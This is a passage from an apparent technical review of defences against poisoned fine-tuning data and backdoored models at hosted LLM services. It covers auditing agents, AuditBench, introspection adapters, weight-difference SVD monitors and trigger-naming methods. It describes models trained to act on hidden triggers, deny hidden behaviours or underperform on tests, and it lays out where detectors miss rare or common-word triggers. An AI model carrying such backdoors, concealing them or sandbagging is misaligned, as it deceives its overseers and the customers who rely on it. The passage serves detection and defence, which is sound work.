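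The procedure runs both answers through the model and records which features are more active in the preferred one. It then groups related features and looks for types of prompt where the difference is unusually large. Another model describes each group in words. The reviewer gets a ranked list of predictions, for example that the data will make the model more flattering when users ask about physics.

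Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for specific types of prompt. The tool also predicted that Dolci would weaken the model's refusals, and the trained model did score lower on safety. A reviewer could have learned of this risk before training, without testing the model on harmful requests.

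Researchers have compared a model's average activations for answers with and without a trait, such as overconfidence. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the trait, sometimes called a persona vector. Persona vectors can help detect traits in training data, but the reviewer has to decide in advance which traits to look for. That is a reasonable way to search for flattery or hostility, but it would be little help in finding a preference for one hotel chain, because a reviewer would be unlikely to think of looking for it.

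These tools are not yet backdoor detectors. The experiments measured how well they predicted general changes in behaviour but did not measure a detection rate for malicious datasets, and the traits the researchers planted had no trigger. The predictions were weaker for specific types of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, the same share as a hundred poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000.

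Supervised fine-tuning data has only one answer per input. A provider could have its base model answer the same inputs and compare those answers with the customer's to see how the data would change the model's behaviour. The provider would still have to separate the poison from the changes the customer is paying for.

### The limit of judging examples singly

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a dataset can teach harmful behaviour even when each example looks harmless. Filters that score each example on its own cannot solve this problem by becoming more accurate, because the individual examples contain nothing to detect. Methods that compare examples have a better chance, but a trigger may not appear in the data at all. Even a provider that vets the file carefully therefore has to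 test the tuned model as well.

### Provenance and suppliers

An honest customer knows where each example came from, which no filter can work out from the text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine. A company that bought poisoned data could lose control of its computers as well as get bad answers from its model.

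The file for a new job may be clean while the tuned model it starts from already has a backdoor from an older file, so a useful provenance record also covers earlier checkpoints and their training data. For each batch of data, it lists the supplier, the delivery date, anyone who later edited the examples, and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. For each tuned model, it lists the model it started from and the batches used to train it.

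Such records make sampling much more efficient. Suppose the travel company has 19,000 examples from its own staff and 1,000 from a new contractor, and that 100 of the contractor's are poisoned. The poison share is then 0.5% in the combined file but 10% in the contractor's batch. If the company reads 29 random examples from the combined file, it has about a 14% chance of finding any poison, compared with 95% if it reads 29 from the batch. The higher share also helps methods that group examples. When Chen and colleagues grouped answers without their first filtering step, the method wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of clean examples at a poison share of 1%, but none at 5%.

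The company could also have its own staff answer some of the contractor's questions without seeing the contractor's answers. The trigger is already in the poisoned questions, so nobody has to guess it, and a person would normally ignore it and answer correctly. The company could then investigate any systematic differences between the two sets of answers. This works best when there is a clearly right answer. Two honest people may recommend different hotels, so there the company would have to check whether the contractor's answers consistently favour one partner.

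Records are also useful after something goes wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method for tracing a bad answer back to the training examples that caused it. The researchers poisoned 5% of a 5,000-example dataset and gave the method prompts that triggered the backdoor. Nearly all the examples it identified were poisoned. Several older methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

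This tracing needs a prompt that already produces the planted behaviour, so it cannot screen a dataset in advance. But if a client complains about a strange answer, the investigator can trace it to the training examples, then to their batch and supplier. The company can then remove everything that supplier delivered, retrain from a base model that was not trained on it, and warn other customers who bought the same data. The company should keep its own copy of every training file, since the provider's checks may not preserve one.

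Provenance records offer little protection against a dishonest account holder, who can invent them. Even genuine records cannot prove that a batch is clean. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the supplier hashed it, and a reputable supplier may have unknowingly passed on poisoned data from a subcontractor or a public website.

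## Auditing the tuned model by questioning it

Once training ends, the provider has the customer's dataset, the base model and the tuned model, and can check them against each other before release. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to do this, an AI system that uses tools to investigate a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. In their tests, it caught roughly half of the malicious jobs. The share of legitimate jobs it would block is much less certain, because the tests covered only five legitimate jobs.

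### From the training data to a trigger

Suppose a customer uploaded Khilar's capital-cities data to a hosted service. The agent chooses what to look at and can request individual lines of the file. One example in eight contains the phrase "Quartz ledger:", so an agent that reads 20 random lines has a 93% chance of seeing it. It may then notice that the answers in those examples repeat the user's wrong guess.

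To test its suspicion, the agent asks both models for a capital city, suggests a wrong one, and repeats the question with the phrase in front. If the tuned model gives the wrong answer only after the phrase, and the base model never does, the agent has found the trigger. The agent only has to try the few odd phrases it read in the file, including any decoys, whereas a tester without the file would have to guess the phrase.

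For larger or less obvious cases, the agent can also request summaries of the whole file, write and run Python code, and run the benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. The benchmark has a standard form and a tailored one, which adds a suspected trigger or a system message from the training data to every prompt. The agent can measure the effect of the addition by comparing the rates of harmful answers with and without it.

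When the agent has enough evidence, usually after about 20 turns, it writes a report and gives a score from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, it should give a 9 or 10 only for severe and systematic safety failures. Egler and colleagues kept the instructions general and did not name particular attacks, so that the agent would also look for new ones.

### What the base model adds

A tuned model may give harmful answers for reasons unrelated to the customer's data. Some prompts also draw harmful answers from the base model, and a strange system message can make any model behave oddly. An auditor can separate these effects from those of the customer's data by asking both models the same questions, with and without the suspected cue.

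One of the malicious jobs fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with 1% malicious examples. The following rates of harmful answers come from an audit of that job, except the base model's rate with an ordinary message, which comes from an audit of another job.

| Model | Ordinary system message | System message from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 51.0% |

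The message alone has no effect on the base model, and with an ordinary message the tuned model looks slightly safer than the base model. Only the combination is dangerous. Subtracting the change in the base model from the change in the tuned model gives the effect of the cue that the training added:

(51.0 − 2.3) − (5.3 − 5.3) = 48.7 percentage points

The comparison is less conclusive when the planted behaviour resembles something the customer legitimately wants. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models internally, warns that a comparison with the base model alone cannot distinguish a backdoor from the other effects of fine-tuning. Comparing answers has the same limitation. A model tuned on the travel company's data should recommend different hotels from the base model, and the agent has to decide which differences the customer intended. If a suspicion is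 serious, the provider could train another copy on the file without the suspect examples and see whether the odd behaviour disappears. That would cost about as much as the original job, so it makes sense only in a few cases.

### What the agent detected

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 OpenAI models through the company's service, eight of them maliciously. Two of the eight answered harmful requests when given a particular system message, two exchanged harmful requests and answers in code, and one came from the job with 1% malicious data. Two more wrote insecure code, one of them only after a trigger. The last learned from number sequences written by a misaligned model. Training on such sequences can pass on the misalignment even though the numbers look harmless.

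The researchers trained the five benign models on general instructions, ordinary helpful conversations, protein data, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. They chose some of these datasets because the data was likely to look suspicious.

Content screening would have helped little. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the malicious datasets. It flagged 10.75% of the ordinary conversations, which the researchers also used to build two of the malicious datasets. In the dataset with 1% malicious examples, every flagged example was harmless.

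The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. That makes 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones per set. The next table gives the percentage of audits of malicious models in which the agent flagged the model, with the score threshold set to allow a given false positive rate.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
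|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questioning and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questioning and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questioning and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
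| All tools except Python | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the fine-tuning data was almost useless, because the agent had nothing to guide its questions. Reading the data without questioning the models worked better but missed most attacks, since the examples in several datasets look harmless. At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks with the full set of tools, more than twice the rate with the data alone and nearly three times the rate with the standard benchmark alone.

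Detection varied by type of attack. The agent learned to read both codes from the examples and used them to question the tuned models, which no fixed benchmark would do. It found the 1% of malicious examples mainly through the summaries. The number sequences were the hardest to detect, and when the agent did flag the model trained on them, it was often because the wording of the requests seemed suspicious, not because of anything in the numbers.

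### The triggered model

Egler and colleagues had trained the triggered model, a GPT-4o, to write insecure code after a trigger. It received some of the highest average risk scores of all 13 models. With all its tools and at a false positive rate of 1%, the agent flagged each of the eight malicious models, including this one, in at least some audits.

In one of these audits, the agent picked out the trigger from the training data and found that it worked only in its exact form. When the agent then ran the benchmark, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the prompts with the trigger and 6.3% without it. The agent scored the job 9 out of 10. Its report also explained how the backdoor worked, so a human reviewer could have repeated the test in minutes.

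This is good evidence that an agent can find a trigger and confirm it, but this trigger was unusually easy to find because about half of the dataset's 12,000 examples contained it. Most of the backdoors in the dose experiments needed far fewer poisoned examples. The table shows the chance that an agent reading ten random lines sees at least one poisoned example.

| Poisoned examples | Examples in total | Chance of seeing one in ten lines |
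|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.5% |

Summaries of the whole file make it less likely that malicious examples will be missed, and they did uncover 10 among 1,000. But those 10 all carried a conspicuous system message, so a summarising model could recognise each one in isolation. Ten examples that each gave a wrong capital city would be easier to overlook.

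Egler and colleagues also think the agent rated this model so severely because its training data probably discussed "sleeper agents", a common name for backdoored models. It might rate a model with an unfamiliar kind of trigger less severely. They expect it could miss triggers defined by meaning instead of fixed wording, and that a sophisticated attacker might mislead it, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

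The agent's instructions also base the score on safety policies, such as refusing harmful requests, so a backdoor that steers clients to an overpriced hotel might get a low score even if the agent found it. A provider could tell the agent what the application is for and ask it to report any hidden condition that changes the model's behaviour. Nobody has published a detection rate for an agent with those instructions.

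### How firm the headline is

With 100 benign audits, a false positive rate of 1% is a single false alarm. At a threshold of 9, the agent with all tools raised one false alarm and flagged 90 of the 160 malicious audits (56.2%). To avoid that false alarm, the provider would have to raise the threshold to 10, which would flag only 10 malicious audits (6.2%). If the one benign audit had scored 8 instead of 9, the provider could have kept the threshold at 9 and flagged 56.2% with no false alarms.

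The result without Python is equally fragile. Removing it cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but hardly changed it at 5%. With or without Python, a randomly chosen malicious audit scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Python was useful for encoding and decoding messages, but that is very unlikely to explain a drop of 52 percentage points. More likely, a few benign audits happened to score a point higher without it.

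By the same overall measure, reading the data alone scored about 85%, slightly better than the full set. The best combination was data, questioning and the tailored benchmark, at 86.5%. Extra tools help the agent find problems in benign models as well as malicious ones. In one audit, the agent disguised a request for ways to destroy property. The base model recognised the request and refused, but the model trained on general instructions listed them. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can make a benign model misbehave.

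Some of the false alarms were about real problems. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly gibberish. The protein model named diseases with great confidence where the base model had expressed doubt, and the agent treated this as false medical information. In one report, the agent gave the protein model a 6, the same score it gave the model trained on number sequences. A provider might well want to know about such problems, but it would need to respond differently to a careless customer than to an attacker.

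Even if the 1% figure were exact for these audits, it would be a poor guide to the rate among other customers. One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 5%. These audits were not independent, because the researchers audited each of five models 20 times. They also chose the threshold after seeing the scores. A provider could get a better estimate by auditing several thousand past jobs that it has good reason to trust. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such jobs without a single false alarm.

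The detection rate is better supported. With two of the smaller sets of tools, the agent detected the attack in 45.3% and 41.9% of audits with no false positives. At a 5% false positive rate, the better sets all detected between 51% and 60%. These results suggest that the agent catches attacks like these in about half of audits.

### Combining several audits

An agent that reads the wrong lines early on may pursue a false lead for the rest of its audit. Egler and colleagues therefore tried a combined audit, in which ten agents audited the same job separately. A lead agent then read their reports, consulted their full transcripts where necessary, and investigated further before giving the final score. All the agents could read the data and question the models, but they had no benchmark or summaries.

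| Audit (data and questioning only) | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The combined audit did far better at low false positive rates, and its detection rate hardly depended on the exact threshold. Its result is therefore more convincing than the single audit's 56.2%, although its zero false positives were measured on the same five benign models. Nobody has tested a combined audit with the full set of tools.

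A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Ten audits cost about $10, so a combined audit would add at least 8% to the price of an average job. The benchmark and the summaries cost extra, especially for large files.

The choice of auditing model also matters. With access to the data and the ability to question the tuned model, OpenAI's o3 caught the malicious model in 16.6% of audits at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B raised the fewest suspicions about benign models but could not get the malicious ones to misbehave. The researchers avoided Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, because its safeguards made it refuse some of the dangerous material. A provider might therefore need a less restricted version of its model for auditing. All of these models are well out of date.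 Current ones are much better at long investigations and would probably do better, but attackers can use them too.

### How many flagged jobs would be malicious

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common malicious jobs are. Suppose a provider audits 100,000 jobs and one in 1,000 is malicious. A detection rate of 56.2% would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs, and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Only about 5% of the roughly 1,055 flagged jobs would be malicious.

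Nobody knows the real proportion of malicious jobs, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Malicious jobs | Detected per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Flagged jobs that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

A lower threshold would not help, because at a false positive rate of 5% the agent would find about four more of the 100 malicious jobs but raise nearly 4,000 more false alarms.

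A provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would therefore turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker, so it needs a second review before blocking any. Suppose that review confirms 90% of the malicious jobs, or about 50 of the 56. For at least half of the confirmed jobs to be malicious, the review has to clear 95% of the 999 false alarms, leaving no more than 50. For nine in ten to be malicious, it has to clear 99.4%. Either way, about half of the original 100 malicious jobs go undetected.

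A reviewer who has new information can realistically aim to clear 95%. At one hour per flagged job, one specialist would need about six months to review the whole set. The specialist could repeat the agent's key test, look at the customer's history and question the customer, but should give more weight to how the two models behave than to the customer's answers.

Running the same audit again would be less useful. If its mistakes were independent, a repeat would cut the 999 false alarms to 10, but it would also cut the 56 detections to about 32. But the agent would probably flag many of the same protein datasets again, so many more than 10 false alarms would remain. The combined audit might be a better intermediate step. Applying it only to the flagged jobs would cost little more than $10,000, compared with at least $1 million for all 100,000. No published experiment has tested the two audits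 in sequence.

If the audit catches about half of backdoored models, an attacker who keeps submitting jobs is likely to get one through within a few attempts, so the provider should also keep a record of flags for each account.

### Auditing without the training data

Some auditors cannot inspect the dataset. An outside researcher or a regulator may have access only to the tuned model, and even a provider may have deleted the dataset by the time somebody reports a problem.

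*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent does in this position. The researchers gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the copies to deny it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. They ran this audit 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

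Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. It easily found behaviours that appear in most answers, such as flattery, but had much more trouble with those that appear only in a particular context. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an agent cannot identify something it never observes, and a benchmark misses a backdoor for the same reason.

One of these models works much like a backdoored one. It gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, but when it could make the model write the user's messages too, it discovered it in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. The agent then asked the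 same questions while posing as an Anthropic researcher and as someone else, and saw that the answers differed.

The model's output had thus revealed part of its training data, which the agent could use as Egler and colleagues' agent used the real file. This worked even for the version trained only on the answers in its training conversations, as models in a hosted service are. However, half of those conversations demonstrated the behaviour. If a model generates user messages roughly in proportion to its training data, and 0.5% of the examples contain a trigger, 100 generated messages would have only about a 39% chance of including it. At 0.05%, the chance would be about 5%.

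Averaged over all 56 models, this technique raised the success rate to 53.2%. The rate reached 58.0% with having the model continue fragments of plain text, and 51.6% with supplying the first words of its answer. All three techniques worked well only when a helper model produced many varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

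Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Hosted fine-tuning usually teaches by demonstration, and models trained that way were harder to audit. In the most difficult group, which had learned from demonstrations and then been trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool raised the rate more than about two percentage points above that of ordinary conversation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that methods that compare a model with its base model also gave large improvements for models trained on documents but almost none for those trained on demonstrations.

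These percentages are not comparable with Egler and colleagues'. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour and the agent knows it, so there is no false positive rate, and the task is easier than deciding whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all. The agent also gets ten guesses per model, which is generous.

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tried a simpler way to extract a model's fine-tuning data. They gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, and then used each answer as the next prompt. The text drifted towards the fine-tuning data and often reached a trigger within a few steps. The method found backdoors in five of six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and 92% of its detections were correct. With a limit of four steps, it still found all five and made no false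 detections. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Anyone who can query a model, including a customer of a hosted service, could use this method, but the researchers did not test it on large proprietary models.

### Training a model to describe itself

An auditor could also ask the tuned model directly what it has learned, but models usually answer such questions unreliably. To improve the answers, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours, including 100 with backdoors. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on often makes new tuned models describe what they have learned too.

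Attaching the add-on requires access to the model's weights, so in a hosted service only the provider can use this method. Preparing the add-on takes substantial resources, but applying it to each new job takes few. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of its audits with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in the same tests. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on nine models trained to answer encoded harmful requests, like two of the models in Egler and colleagues' study. At least one of five guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once. The guesses described the harmful answers but never mentioned the encoding that triggered them.

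The descriptions can also be wrong about the trigger. Two further models, from the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately underperform on tests, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the add-on, 33.0% of their answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance. But many of these answers included subjects and passwords from the add-on's training, and 15.8% of other models' answers contained similar claims without justification.

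Shenoy and colleagues list this high false positive rate as a main limitation. They had no benign tuned models of the same size for comparison, so nobody knows how often the add-on would wrongly flag an innocent customer's model. A provider should treat its output as suspicions to check. The auditing agent could then search the training data for each suspected trigger and test it on both the base and the tuned model with only a few questions.

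## Inspecting weights and activations

A provider can inspect the internals of a tuned model as well as prompt it. Unlike the customer, the provider has the weights of both the base model and the tuned model, so it can subtract one from the other to get the exact change that training made. If the service uses LoRA, the small set of trained parameters already represents that change.

The weights stay the same once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights, layer by layer, for each input. A backdoor is always in the weights but affects the activations only when the trigger is present. Inspecting the weights might therefore reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered, while a monitor that reads activations can detect one only when the trigger appears in an input.

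### The main directions of a weight change

Each layer of a model contains several large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W turns a list of activations a into a new list, Wa. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the output changes by ΔWa. In Llama 2 7B, an open model, a typical matrix of this kind has more than 16 million entries, far too many for a person to read. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the change as a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

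ΔW = σ<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

Each part responds to a pattern v in the incoming activations and adds a pattern u to the output, with strength σ. The patterns v and u are the directions of the change. If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, the first part accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the total squared size of the change, so an inspector can learn a lot from that one pair of directions.

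There is reason to expect a backdoor among the strong parts. One training step on one input changes the matrix by a multiple of gv<sup>T</sup>, where v is the incoming activations and g depends on the error. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that any number of steps add up to a single part if they all have the same v. Poisoned examples that share a trigger phrase should produce similar activations at that phrase, so their effects should add up in nearly the same way.

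If 100 poisoned examples each push the weights one unit in the same direction, their total push is 100. If 10,000 clean examples each push one unit in a random direction, their total is also only about √10,000 = 100, spread over many directions. But real clean examples share a task and a style, so they create strong directions too. The hard part is separating these from the attacker's directions.

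### Monitoring activity along the main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It runs the tuned model on a large sample of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The method then flags any conversation in which even one token's similarity falls outside a recorded range. The defender needs the base model and the ordinary conversations, but doesn't need the training data, poisoned examples or any knowledge of the trigger.

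The size of the sample limits the false positive rate. The newest of n ordinary conversations has a 1/n chance of landing above a given range and a 1/n chance of landing below it, so with t ranges the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. The method keeps 2,320 ranges for a 32-layer model, which puts the limit at about 10% with 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because one unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

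Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of triggered conversations that the method flagged before the model started its answer and by the end of the answer.

| Training method | Type of trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
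| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Stated year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Subject of the conversation | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
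| Poisoned human ratings | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, omitting the 67%. They attribute that result to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already included the backdoor's activity. When they repeated the experiment with rare words, the method flagged 53% of prompts before the answer but still only 70% by the end, so common words explain at most part of the failure. Still, if the trigger is an angry tone or a question that clients often ask, ordinary traffic will contain it and the method will treat it as normal.

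Simpler comparisons did much worse. On the five models with poisoned human ratings, flagging prompts by the overall size of the difference in activations between the tuned and base models caught 12% to 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate. Size alone does not distinguish the effects of poisoning from those of the safety training the models received at the same time. BEAT, a method that only queries the model, caught 0.3% to 32%. A standard search for patterns in the activations separated triggered prompts from others when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10.

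The base model was essential. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the tuned weights alone, detection on the same five models ranged from 7% to 100%, even with a false positive rate of about 10%. A provider always has the right base model to subtract, while an outsider who downloads a suspect model may not.

These results come from training data with an unusually high concentration of poisoned examples. For the fully fine-tuned models, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger and most of the rest were ordinary chat or refusals, so there was little to learn from the data except the backdoor. Data quality also mattered. With an earlier, less consistent dataset, the method flagged between 56% and 99% of triggered conversations by the end of the answer, depending on the trigger.

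Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to find out what fine-tuning had taught three public models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that activated each direction most and least. Emoji came up in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, against one or two for the other models, and Qwen used emoji more often in a follow-up test. But a subject's prominence among the directions was a poor guide to its share of the fine-tuning data. For OLMo 7B, prompts for an image generator made up about 0.1% of the data and appeared in three summaries, while political content made up 2% to 4% and appeared in none. A provider therefore could not count on the main directions to reveal a backdoor if poisoned examples made up 0.5% of the data.

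### Naming the trigger

Khilar's method asks which word in the vocabulary the weight change affects most. The defender needs the base model and about six clean tuned models made from it, which a provider could assemble easily. First, the method runs the base model to find the activations x(k) that each token k produces in the early layers. It then computes how strongly the weight difference between the suspect and a clean tuned model acts on that token:

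r(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

The raw ranking is useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model amplifies much the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean models. The method therefore measures how unusual each score is:

z(k) = (r(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In a test with three trigger designs, it found the trigger every time with this standardisation and never without it.

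For the capital-cities model, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger", part of the real trigger. Khilar fixed the rules in advance, and the method then identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors across SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models. An auditing agent could search the customer's file for that token to find the whole phrase.

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, two of six clean models were wrongly flagged because Khilar had trained them at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and every backdoored model in that run was still flagged. But six clean models are too few to give a useful false positive rate, since zero false alarms in six is compatible with a true rate of up to about 39%.

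Khilar tested the method on one artificial task, with one planted behaviour, a poison share of 12.5% and models of no more than half a billion parameters. Because the method returns a word, it cannot identify a trigger made of digits or very short words, and it may miss one based on tone or subject.

The backdoor does not depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%, so a provider cannot repair the model by undoing the changes that the method found. In another case, the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that further training had already destroyed, so a provider should confirm the result by running the model.

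### Isolating a hidden behaviour

Two methods presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, try to make the tuned model reveal its behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls the first SVD rank truncation. The auditor keeps only the strongest part of each weight change, adds it to the base model and asks the resulting model about its habits. The hope is that the strongest part holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training to conceal it.

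*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, an online post about the same technique, measures how far one part dominates a change with the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …) / σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>

A change with strengths of 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.1, while one with three equally strong parts has a stable rank of 3. In the AuditBench model that the post examines most closely, stable ranks were mostly between 1 and 2. The researchers asked each of 56 truncated models 15 questions and had GPT-5 make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. For models that had learned the behaviour from documents, at least one guess was right 85% to 98% of the time. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the figure was 18% to 38%, about the same as without the technique.

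The lower figures are the relevant ones for hosted tuning because it also teaches by example. The method did worst on behaviours that appear only in some contexts, as a backdoor does. It also depends on the change having one dominant part. On a model trained to exploit 52 different biases in a scoring system, keeping one part of the change revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three biases. A customer's model that has learned a house style, a set of products and a backdoor would probably resemble this model more than the ones in AuditBench.

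The other ICML method, adversarial decoding, works during text generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It exaggerates the differences between the tuned model's token probabilities and those of a reference model, so that words the tuned model has learned to suppress appear in its output. It performed about as well as rank truncation and also worked without the base model, using a reference model with safety instructions in its prompt.

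In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) look for a hidden preference for particular brands or viewpoints, which is closer to the dishonest travel assistant. They train a small add-on to reproduce the difference between a suspect model and its base, which amplifies the preference until it shows up in the text. Like the ICML methods, this could help an auditor who does not know what behaviour to look for. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, also from ICML 2026, shows the need for such help. One team hid a harmful behaviour in one of two similar models, and the other team could audit language models effectively only with hints about the behaviour. The auditing team's perfect score was on image classifiers, also with hints.

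A provider that already suspects a particular behaviour can also test for it by fine-tuning the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters towards the suspected behaviour and checks how readily it appears. After this training, a model that already had the behaviour shows it more strongly than one that did not. The technique distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, their base model, but training too many parameters removed the difference.

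### Finding a poisoned task

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison triggered by a whole task. For example, a poisoned model might promote one company whenever it writes a short poem. The defender doesn't need weights or training data, only the outputs of the tuned and base models and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The defender also needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one. The paper used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

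The first stage gives both models the same text and compares their probabilities for each next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The three tasks with the largest average difference go to the second stage, where the method collects answers from both models and looks for phrases of up to six words that never appear in the base model's answers. It reports poisoning if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers to a task.

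Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. This mix is much closer to a realistic fine-tuning job than the half-poisoned data in *Watch the Weights*. The method detected planted content across a range of settings, with few false positives on clean models, and worked best where the attack was most effective.

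Because of its 60% threshold, the method is good at detecting a biased task but poor at detecting a rare trigger within a task. If the travel assistant promoted its partner in nearly every answer about hotels, the partner's name would pass the threshold. If it did so in only one answer in 100, the name would fall far below the threshold and the method would classify the model as clean.

Sun and colleagues found that, in the first stage, differences in hidden states and attention located the poisoned task no better than output probabilities did. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) similarly reports that a language model comparing two models' answers described their differences about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder. A provider should check that an internal method beats comparing outputs before adopting it. But when a trigger is rare, the outputs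 show no difference, while the weights may still hold a trace of the backdoor.

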